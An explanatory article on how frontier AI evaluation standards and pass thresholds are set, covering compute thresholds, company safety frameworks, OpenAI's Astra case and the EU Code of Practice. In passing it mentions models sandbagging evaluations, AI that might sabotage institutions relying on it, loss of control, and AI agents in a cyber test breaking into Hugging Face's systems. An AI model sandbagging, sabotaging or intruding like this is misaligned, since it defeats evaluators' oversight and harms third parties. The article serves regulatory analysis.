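# Evaluation standards and pass thresholds in AI regulation: who writes them and how they are chosen

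## What tests and thresholds do in AI regulation

An evaluation standard in AI regulation is a rule about how to test an AI model, covering the tasks it must attempt, the conditions and the scoring. A pass threshold is the test result that triggers a consequence for the company that built the model, such as a duty to report, an order to add protections or a bar on release. Both apply mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, because regulators expect these to be the first that could help someone make a biological weapon or cripple a power grid. For some years company policy determined the consequences, but in the European Union they are now a matter of law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect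 AI models, block market access*, 2026). These powers make it important who chooses the tests and who sets the thresholds, and neither question is settled.

### Kinds of test

A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do, usually with its safeguards switched off. For example, testers might check whether the model can find a flaw in a piece of software that would let an attacker in. A *safeguard evaluation* measures how well the protections hold. Testers might spend a week trying to get advice on nerve agents from a model that normally refuses to give it. The same model can have alarming results on the first and reassuring results on the second. If a model can provide a great deal of dangerous chemistry knowledge but reliably refuses to, the public is safe only as long as nobody steals the model and removes the refusals.

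Many capability evaluations are *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as five hundred chemistry questions with an answer key. They let testers compare models and are cheap to rerun on new ones, but they don't measure how well people perform with a model's help. An *uplift trial* measures this. Researchers might give half of a group of volunteers a model and the other half only the internet, set everyone the same laboratory task, and compare the results. Experts who met at the AI Action Summit in France thought such human studies were crucial for tracking known risks and spotting new ones, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a summary of the discussion.

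*Red-teaming* is the loosest of these terms. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a note by the law firm WilmerHale, describes it as simulating attacks or misuse to work out how to prevent them. For example, a company might hire a former hacker to spend a month trying to get its model to help with ransomware. Red-teaming doesn't require a fixed list of tasks, so two good teams can report different findings.

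### Kinds of threshold

Regulators and companies have used three kinds of threshold. A *compute threshold* is an amount of computation used to train a model. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a model is dangerous enough to need further measures, such as the ability to give a novice clear instructions for making a lethal pathogen. A *risk threshold* is a limit on the likelihood and size of harm. A well-known example comes from aviation, where the US regulator wants the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing to stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a possible version for AI, in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a stated amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points.

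Risk is closest to what people care about, but it is the hardest to measure. Anyone with the training records can add up compute, while testing a capability takes skill and time. Estimating the risk from a general-purpose model is currently close to guesswork, because there are hardly any past accidents to go on. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes capability thresholds as a compromise between compute and risk thresholds, and as the kind that companies most often use. It also describes a newer variant, the outcome-based threshold, for which a company lists the outcomes it considers intolerable and tests whether its model would uniquely enable a scenario that leads to one. These terms are not used consistently. Koessler and colleagues point out that OpenAI once published a set of capability thresholds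 under the name "risk thresholds".

Thresholds also do two jobs. A *trigger threshold* is the line at which duties begin to apply to a model. An *acceptance threshold* is the line below which the remaining risk is low enough for training or release to go ahead. Similarly, a lorry's weight may decide whether it needs an annual inspection, while the state of its brakes decides whether it passes. A fair number of complaints about compute thresholds rest on the same mistake as objecting to the weight limit because a heavy lorry can be safe. Capability thresholds can do either job, which adds to the confusion. Koessler and colleagues describe a rule under which a company may proceed if its model falls below the capability threshold, or if the model is above it and adequate safety measures are in place. Crossing the line triggers a duty to add safeguards, and a safeguard evaluation then has to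 show that they are good enough.

### One model through the chain

In a hypothetical case, a regulator fears that someone with no laboratory training will use a model called Larch to grow and release a dangerous virus. Nobody can test for that directly, so the regulator instead uses 200 questions about what goes wrong in virology experiments, of the kind working virologists answer from experience. Larch answers 124 correctly, or 62%. The threshold is 50%, slightly above the score of a panel of virologists. Because Larch scored above the threshold, the company may not release it until the company has added filters for biology questions and outside testers have tried and failed to get round them.

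Each of these steps could have been different without anyone making a mistake. The regulator could have worried about another harm. The US frontier statutes define catastrophic risk as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, as Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, and leave discrimination and surveillance to other laws. The test could have been an uplift trial, which would have measured the feared harm more directly but taken months. The score depended on *elicitation*, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. Suppose Larch scored 62% with web search and the best of ten attempts, but only 46% with one attempt and no search. The choice between those methods would determine which side of the cut-off it fell on. A cut-off of 65% would have allowed its release with either score. The rule could also have required a letter to the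 regulator instead of a hold on release.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, divide the policymaker's task into much the same sequence of questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, where to set the threshold, and what to require of models above it. They call the questions interdependent, and Larch shows why. A 50% cut-off that seems reasonable when the consequence is a letter may seem far too low when it is a six-month delay.

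Some of these choices are about measurement. Experiments can show, for example, whether a good score on the questions predicts success in a laboratory. The choice of harm depends on what a society most wants to avoid, and the cut-off is also partly a value judgement. Lowering it to 40% would hold up more harmless models, including some that vaccine researchers were waiting for, while raising it to 70% would let more dangerous ones through. Better tests reduce both kinds of error, but someone still has to decide how many harmless models it is worth delaying to stop one dangerous one. Koessler and colleagues break that decision down into how to weigh harms against benefits, how far the cost of safety measures should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of it. They would prefer to set a tolerable level of risk first and then work out the capability at which a model would exceed it, which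 makes the value judgement explicit from the start but doesn't remove it. The OECD summary describes thresholds as answering the question "how safe is safe enough?", and a precise-looking probability can hide how much of that answer is a judgement.

Any threshold will also be somewhat arbitrary, whatever method is used to choose it. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early and influential proposal, admitted that it was unclear where "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities begin. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, reply that a speed limit of 65 miles per hour is no less arbitrary than one of 66, and that governments set speed limits anyway. That seems right, but a speed limit restricts speed itself, which makes crashes worse. Larch's 62% is a quiz score, and it takes several assumptions to get from that score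 to the risk of an outbreak.

### Why the first laws counted computing power

The first laws avoided most of these difficulties by using thresholds for training compute, the total number of operations that computers perform in training a model. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. An Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so reaching 10^25 in a week would take about 53,000 of them. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53, signed that September, uses the same number to define a frontier model. Orrick's *California's Transparency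 in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. California reserves its strictest rules for developers with revenue of at least $500 million. New York and Illinois have since adopted language similar to California's frontier-model definition, according to Maldonado.

Heim and Koessler make the best case for counting the operations used in training. Developers can estimate the number before training starts, early enough for a regulator to ask for precautions such as protection against theft. A company that rents out the chips can check the number without seeing the model. Cheating is hard because using less compute produces a worse model, all else equal, while a developer may be able to get a low benchmark score deliberately. Training also costs more as the number of operations rises. Heim and Koessler put the computing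 bill in 2024 at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, so most start-ups and universities fall below a high threshold.

Compute is indirectly related to danger. More compute lowers a model's loss (its average prediction error) regularly enough that researchers speak of scaling laws. Lower loss tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk. Each of these relationships is loose, and Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk.

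Several developments have weakened the links further. Better algorithms get the same ability out of less compute. Distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a large one, passes on much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. Newer reasoning models do much of their computing after training, when they answer questions. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, while the fine-tuning itself usually added around 1% to the total. The 1% figure dates from 2024, and developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning. Still, it suggests that adding later training to the count, as California does, may capture little of what that training achieves. Weil and colleagues defend compute on the narrower ground that, for any fixed amount of computing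 at the time of answering, the model with more training tends to do better.

A fixed threshold also covers more models over time. No model had crossed 10^26 when Biden signed the order. The first was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The 2030 projection ranges from 61 to 528 depending on investment, but even the low figure is well above the handful lawmakers had in mind. For the lower European threshold of 10^25, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028. The AI Act obliges the Commission to update the threshold when necessary. Experts and EU governments had urged it to do so, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold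 a looming test* (2026), but as of April 2026 it had made no commitment, and the figure in the Act was unchanged in late July.

Compute is easy to measure, but mainly for the developer. The research group Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25 up to about mid-2025 and could not rule out another 22, because many companies do not publish their compute figures. Its estimates based on benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

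Compute can still be useful as a trigger, but these problems make it a poor guide to what should happen next. Heim and Koessler therefore want it used only as an "initial filter", with capability evaluations to decide which protections a model needs. European law partly follows this approach. A developer above the threshold can contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. California's legislature conceded in the findings of SB 53, in the text archived by AGORA (2025), that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk too, but left that problem to later legislation.

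### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

Companies had promised to test their models before any of these laws existed. In July 2023, several agreed to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a set of eight voluntary commitments covering models more powerful than any then on the market. They promised to have their own staff and outsiders red-team new models for dangers including biological, chemical and cyber threats, and to publish reports on their safety evaluations. The document affirmed a general duty to make products safe but set no thresholds, so a company could have reported an alarming result and released the model anyway without breaking any of the eight specific commitments.

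The next round, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, dealt with that gap. Sixteen companies, including Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024), which AGORA reproduces. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies would choose the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and could base them on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people would use the model. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. By March 2025, four more companies had joined and twelve companies had published safety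 policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

There are now six competing views on who should set the thresholds and how. The first is that developers should set and publish their own, since they know their models best and can revise a policy faster than a legislature can revise a law. The second is that thresholds should be set by standards bodies and through negotiated codes such as the EU's Code of Practice. The third is that security agencies should set them, partly in secret, because publishing which capabilities make a model dangerous might help an attacker. The fourth is that governments should license outside auditors to do the checking, so that no company assesses itself. The fifth is that regulators should first fix an acceptable level of risk, as they do for aircraft and nuclear plants, and derive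 the tests from that. The sixth is that the law should not rest on test scores.

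## The view that developers should set and publish their own thresholds

This view is the closest to current practice. The companies that build frontier models already publish *frontier safety frameworks*, policies that state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model has them. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies have published their own since the Seoul summit, according to the Frontier Model Forum's survey of its members' frameworks.

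### Why developers want the job

Developers know their models best and have access to them before anyone else. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tests a version of each model that almost never refuses requests, using the highest settings and the best tools available, to approximate what a skilled attacker could get out of it. Outsiders can run those tests only if the company gives them that version.

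Anthropic's experience is also good evidence that test methods change faster than rules. Its first policy, in September 2023, fixed several methods in advance, including how much computing to use for elicitation and how large a safety margin to leave below a threshold. Thirteen months later Anthropic removed them. It explained in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that its most accurate tests were changing so often that asking even its own board to approve them in advance was impractical. Getting approval from a legislature would take longer still.

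The fact that benchmarks change is a good reason to keep test methods out of statutes, but a weaker reason to leave thresholds to companies, because the ability to help a novice make a known pathogen stays dangerous whichever benchmark is in use.

The Frontier Model Forum also argues for setting thresholds before anyone needs them. Protections against biological and cyber misuse can take a long time to build, so a company that waits for an alarming result may have nothing ready. Without preset thresholds, safety decisions "may become more ad hoc". An if-then rule also saves a company from building expensive protections against abilities its models may not have for years.

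Finally, publication lets other people judge a developer's policy. OpenAI says it shares what it learns "so that society can make well-informed choices to manage new risks". Some evidence suggests that this works. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its policy. The October 2024 entry lists four ways the company had fallen short of the earlier version. For example, one round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, an omission that can make a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. After it rewrote the policy in February 2026, readers pointed out two unclear passages, and it clarified both within six weeks.

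But Anthropic chose to disclose those lapses, and readers could spot the unclear passages because they were in the published text. Publishing a policy doesn't help outsiders catch a bad judgement about evidence they haven't seen.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. Both have two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, a lower one for helping novices with known weapons and an upper one for new weapons. OpenAI calls its two levels High and Critical, and also sets them for cyberattacks. The Critical threshold for cyberattacks refers to *zero-day exploits*, which are attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about.

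| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, lower threshold | The model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | High: the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats |
| Biology and chemistry, upper threshold | The model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons | Critical: the model can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
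| Cyber, lower threshold | None | High: the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" |
| Cyber, upper threshold | None | Critical: the model can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who then inform the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group and under the oversight of a board committee |
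| What follows | At the lower threshold, Anthropic keeps up its existing filters, access controls and security. At the upper one, it extends them to more uses. | At High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before release. At Critical, it must also have them during development and, until it has specified them, "halt further development". |

The biggest difference is in the cyber rows, because Anthropic's policy does not specify how good at hacking a model would have to be before the company did anything more. Anthropic's other two thresholds concern AI systems that might sabotage the institutions relying on them, and AI that automates research. Anthropic says it manages other risks outside this policy.

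When the Forum surveyed its members, before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, Google had "Critical Capability Levels", which served much the same purpose as OpenAI's thresholds. Meta instead started from a threat scenario, such as the development of a biological weapon, and asked which abilities were essential to it. One of its examples was "PhD level proficiency in biology". It then rated the model Moderate, High or Critical by how far it could enable the catastrophe in the form Meta planned to release. The same model could therefore get a worse rating as a free download than as a closed service.

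Even when two companies worry about the same harm, they measure it against different baselines. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical virology model, helps novices about as much as a model anyone can already download for free. OpenAI compares that help with the tools available in 2021, so Larch could well count as High. Meta asks whether a model enables something that existing tools, including other frontier models, do not, and by that test Larch might add nothing. Microsoft also includes freely downloadable models in its baseline. Because the baselines differ, a regulator would learn very little about Larch from reading that it was below one company's threshold and above another's.

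The wording is also imprecise, since neither Anthropic's "significantly" nor OpenAI's "meaningful" is defined by a number. For each automated test, OpenAI chooses in advance a score at which a model may have crossed a threshold, but it makes the final decision by "holistic judgment". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the framework gives little detail about the tests or how sure the company has to be, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

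OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, answers part of this. It explains that a low score can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has it, so someone has to weigh the rest of the evidence. When OpenAI could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has treated the model as having crossed it. That rule is cautious and better than following a test score mechanically, but outsiders still can't predict what the company will do with a given result.

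### From company policy to law

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they identify and limit catastrophic risks, but lets them choose the thresholds. New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) takes the same approach. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counts the companies' policies, which predate both statutes, among the foundations of those laws and of the EU's AI Act.

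A duty to publish has some value because a company can no longer decline to have a policy and must disclose any changes to it. OpenAI promises to publish and justify any material change to its Frontier Governance Framework within 30 days.

The law has also led companies to keep two sets of rules. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, but OpenAI (2026) describes the older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic's policy likewise uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and leaves the statutory definitions to separate compliance documents.

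OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its legal document covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Yet both documents describe dangerous biological and cyber abilities in almost the same words. OpenAI set these thresholds with thousands of casualties in mind and now uses them for a law where the cutoff is 50 deaths. The same thresholds may suit both purposes, but OpenAI gives no argument for that in either document.

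OpenAI's strictest promise, to halt development at the Critical level, is also missing from the legal document it wrote for the regulator. There, OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", and it decides what is acceptable.

OpenAI would like Congress to adopt the same model. Its paper *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal framework based on the state laws. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, this would mean codifying SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The proposal would appeal to a company that already has its own framework, because its rivals would have to publish one too and it would keep control of its thresholds.

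The Trump administration has relied on promises instead. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page text sets out four layers of control. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks again, and an independent board committee oversees the other three layers. The accord creates no legal requirements, but Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

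The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed a timetable with the administration's AI task force. Stan set it out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls in place and should aim to have held a board committee meeting.

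Neither the timetable nor the accord as Mascellino describes it defines the minimum, so for now each company decides what it means. They list no tests, set no level of capability that would require a company to act, and do not require the six companies to adopt the same standard. A company could meet the January deadline by writing down a standard that its models already satisfy. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies did agree to meet regularly to work out common standards, so a shared minimum may yet emerge.

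### When a developer moves its own line

A company that sets its own limits can also change them. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026. Some changes made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, gained the power to approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers. Some changes also relaxed the policy, as in May 2025, when Anthropic dropped sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its security standard had to withstand. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting round a model's refusals, and that theft by an insider was unlikely to lead to this.

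The rewrite of 24 February 2026 went much further. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in the original policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version drops that commitment. For each threshold, it lists what Anthropic plans to do and, in a separate column, what the whole industry should do to keep risks low. Anthropic writes of the industry measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

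Anthropic's reason is competition. It argues that if one developer paused development to improve its protections while others continued with weak ones, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

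Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay both concern models powerful enough to automate AI research. It will hold back such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if all its competitors at that level have strong protections and its own are worse. The first condition is unlikely to be met in a close race, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether either applies.

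Like Anthropic, Google and OpenAI make their limits depend on their rivals. Google wrote in its framework that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". In a form of marginal-risk reasoning, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. It must say publicly that it is doing so, stay more protective than the rival, and not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

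The competition argument is reasonable for a company deciding what to promise, but it is a poor defence of letting companies set their own thresholds. If a careful developer can't safely keep a strict limit while its rivals ignore it, the obvious remedy is a limit that also binds the rivals.

The companies can reply that they have slowed down voluntarily. The fullest example is OpenAI's handling of its Astra model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold, and OpenAI paused any work on the model that did not meet new security rules. Another reason for caution was that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had responded by pausing part of the training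 of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added that its largest planned training run was on hold, and that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

These were real sacrifices, and the framework clearly influenced what OpenAI did. But some work on Astra continued under the stricter controls, although the framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards for the Critical level. The 2025 version did not specify them, and OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August it was still promising to "evolve" the framework. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the Critical rating, described what the safeguards for such a model had to cover, and declared Astra's good enough. It released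 the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI may well have been right about the safeguards, but it had written the threshold, decided that Astra had crossed it, determined what should follow, and judged whether its own safeguards were adequate.

Anthropic also left itself free to pause for reasons that its policy doesn't list, and has since done so. On 30 November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with the pace of development, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The policy didn't require this pause, so it counts against the idea that companies will always put speed first, although a company that pauses voluntarily can also resume whenever it chooses.

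The developers don't claim the final say on how much risk is acceptable. In its survey, the Forum concludes that the trade-off between risks and benefits "requires inclusive public discourse" and a say for many groups, and that companies can contribute by being open about their own thresholds. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and wrote there that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". In its policy, Anthropic says it would prefer third parties to determine which developers must make a case that their models are safe, and whether that case is adequate. Until governments set that up, it suggests, standards bodies and auditors could review the arguments on a voluntary basis.

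## The view that standards bodies and negotiated codes should set the rules

Europe has long split product regulation into two jobs. Legislators state the goal, for example that a toy must not choke a small child. Experts and affected groups then write the detail, such as the size of the cylinder testers use to find parts small enough to swallow. Supporters of this view want to regulate AI the same way, with legislators naming the harms and the tests set by a standards body or in a negotiated code.

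A parliament can decide that AI must not help anyone make a virus, but it is badly placed to decide how many attempts a model should get at a virology question. A common standard also eases the competition problem that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, because it applies to a company's rivals too. It gives companies legal certainty, because those that follow it know before launch that regulators will presume their products lawful. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards bodies, makes this argument for the first standard under the AI Act. Following such a standard is optional, but a company that uses its own method must itself prove that it meets the law.

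### How a harmonised standard comes about

A *harmonised standard* begins with a formal request from the European Commission. For AI, the Commission sent one in May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, divides the drafting among working groups of experts. The national bodies then open each draft to public comment and vote on it. JTC 21's second working group wrote EN 18286, which covers quality management. DIN took comments on the German version until 20 April (DIN, 2026), and CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026.

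At that point EN 18286 still had no special legal force. A standard gains it once the Commission has checked that the standard does what the request asked for and cited it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. The Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Manufacturers who rely on a cited standard are "automatically deemed compliant" with the corresponding legislation, the Commission told the European Ombudsman. This presumption of conformity, as lawyers call it, extends only to the legal requirements that the standard covers, and a regulator can still rebut it with evidence that a product breaks the law.

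EN 18286 applies to what the Act calls high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure, and sets out how a company should organise and document its work. It contains nothing like a pass mark for a frontier model. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging are still in preparation.

An international committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, works on the same subjects worldwide. It offers a shared vocabulary and standards that companies outside Europe already use, and JTC 21 can adopt its texts. Adopting SC 42's text did not work for quality management. SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, in December 2023. But as Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the AI Act, so the Europeans wrote their own. Part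 of the difficulty is that international management standards usually treat risk as a threat to an organisation's objectives, while the Act is about risk to other people. For example, a company that insures itself against lawsuits from rejected job applicants reduces its own risk but does nothing to protect the applicants.

CEN and CENELEC were late in drafting the European standards meant to help companies comply with the law on time. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026. By then they had delivered one harmonised standard. The delay had already contributed to a change in the law. In the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, legislators named the late standards as one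 reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

### A code in place of a standard

Frontier models are handled separately. A harmonised standard for general-purpose models would carry the same presumption of conformity, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked for one. Until it does, companies can use the Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Its legal effect is weaker than a standard's, and following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues,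 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*).

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. The chairs for the safety chapter were AI researcher Matthias Samwald, Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. They wrote several drafts in nine months, with comments from AI companies, civil society groups and other experts. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to the Code as a whole.

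Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected to the third draft of the code because assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final text partly addresses this complaint. Companies must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also consider a longer list that includes discrimination and damage to democratic processes, but they decide which of those risks their model poses.

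Twenty-one companies have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act but has to show compliance another way.

#### What it asks of evaluations

The safety chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, meaning that the result is accurate in the test setting and the model has not, for instance, seen the answers in training. They also need external validity, meaning that the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. Other researchers must be able to reproduce the results. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, using tools at least as good as those ordinary users are likely to have. They must also guard against *sandbagging*, in which a model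 deliberately performs below its ability.

The testers should have the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, for most risks, at least 20 business days to test it. Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already passed the process or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. If the company relies on safeguards, it must test them by having people try to break them. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report with all relevant results, the elicitation methods, any comparison with human scores and at least five random samples of the model's work from each relevant evaluation.

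These rules would settle whether to test Larch, the hypothetical virology model, with web search and repeated attempts, which raised its score from 46% to 62%. Someone trying to grow a virus could search the web and ask again, so the company would have to test the model under similar conditions.

The chapter lists question sets, red-teaming and uplift trials as examples of acceptable methods, but it doesn't name a benchmark or set a score. It asks for evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", which it defines as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. This wording makes the duty stricter as research improves, without any amendment to the text. However, a company and a regulator could easily disagree about what the state of the art was in a particular month.

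#### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Commitment 4 covers thresholds. For each of the four mandatory risks, a company must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one above the model's current level. It must explain and justify how it uses the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add protections and repeat the assessment before proceeding, and it may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

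The company sets all of these thresholds itself. In Larch's case, the company would have chosen the 50% threshold. It could instead have chosen 65% and argued in writing that a virology quiz overstates what a novice could do in a laboratory. The AI Office would read the argument, but the Code gives no figure to compare with the company's. The company also chooses the size of the safety margin, which only has to be "appropriate".

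Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, think it still matters that a company has to fix its criteria in advance, because it then can't quietly become more tolerant when a promising model is ready for launch. This does constrain companies, but only to a degree, because they can revise their frameworks. They must record how and why in a changelog and give the AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days. A company that raised its threshold a month before a model crossed it would have to explain the change, but it wouldn't automatically have broken the Code.

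The requirement that tiers be measurable has also been hard to meet. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared five companies' frameworks with Commitment 4. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta mostly described their thresholds in words. Only xAI relied on numbers, such as a model answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It had not tied these numbers to any particular threat, so they were not obviously better than a careful description. Some of these frameworks have since changed.

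Producing the right document is also easier than producing the right threshold. METR (2025) has published a free safety framework template, based mainly on the Code, with placeholders for a company to fill in. METR warns that it does not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

The European system is therefore close to the developers' view on how thresholds should be chosen. The main difference is that a regulator receives the company's reasoning and can act on it.

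### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026. Fines under the Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The Commission can also demand extra protections or have a model withdrawn. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

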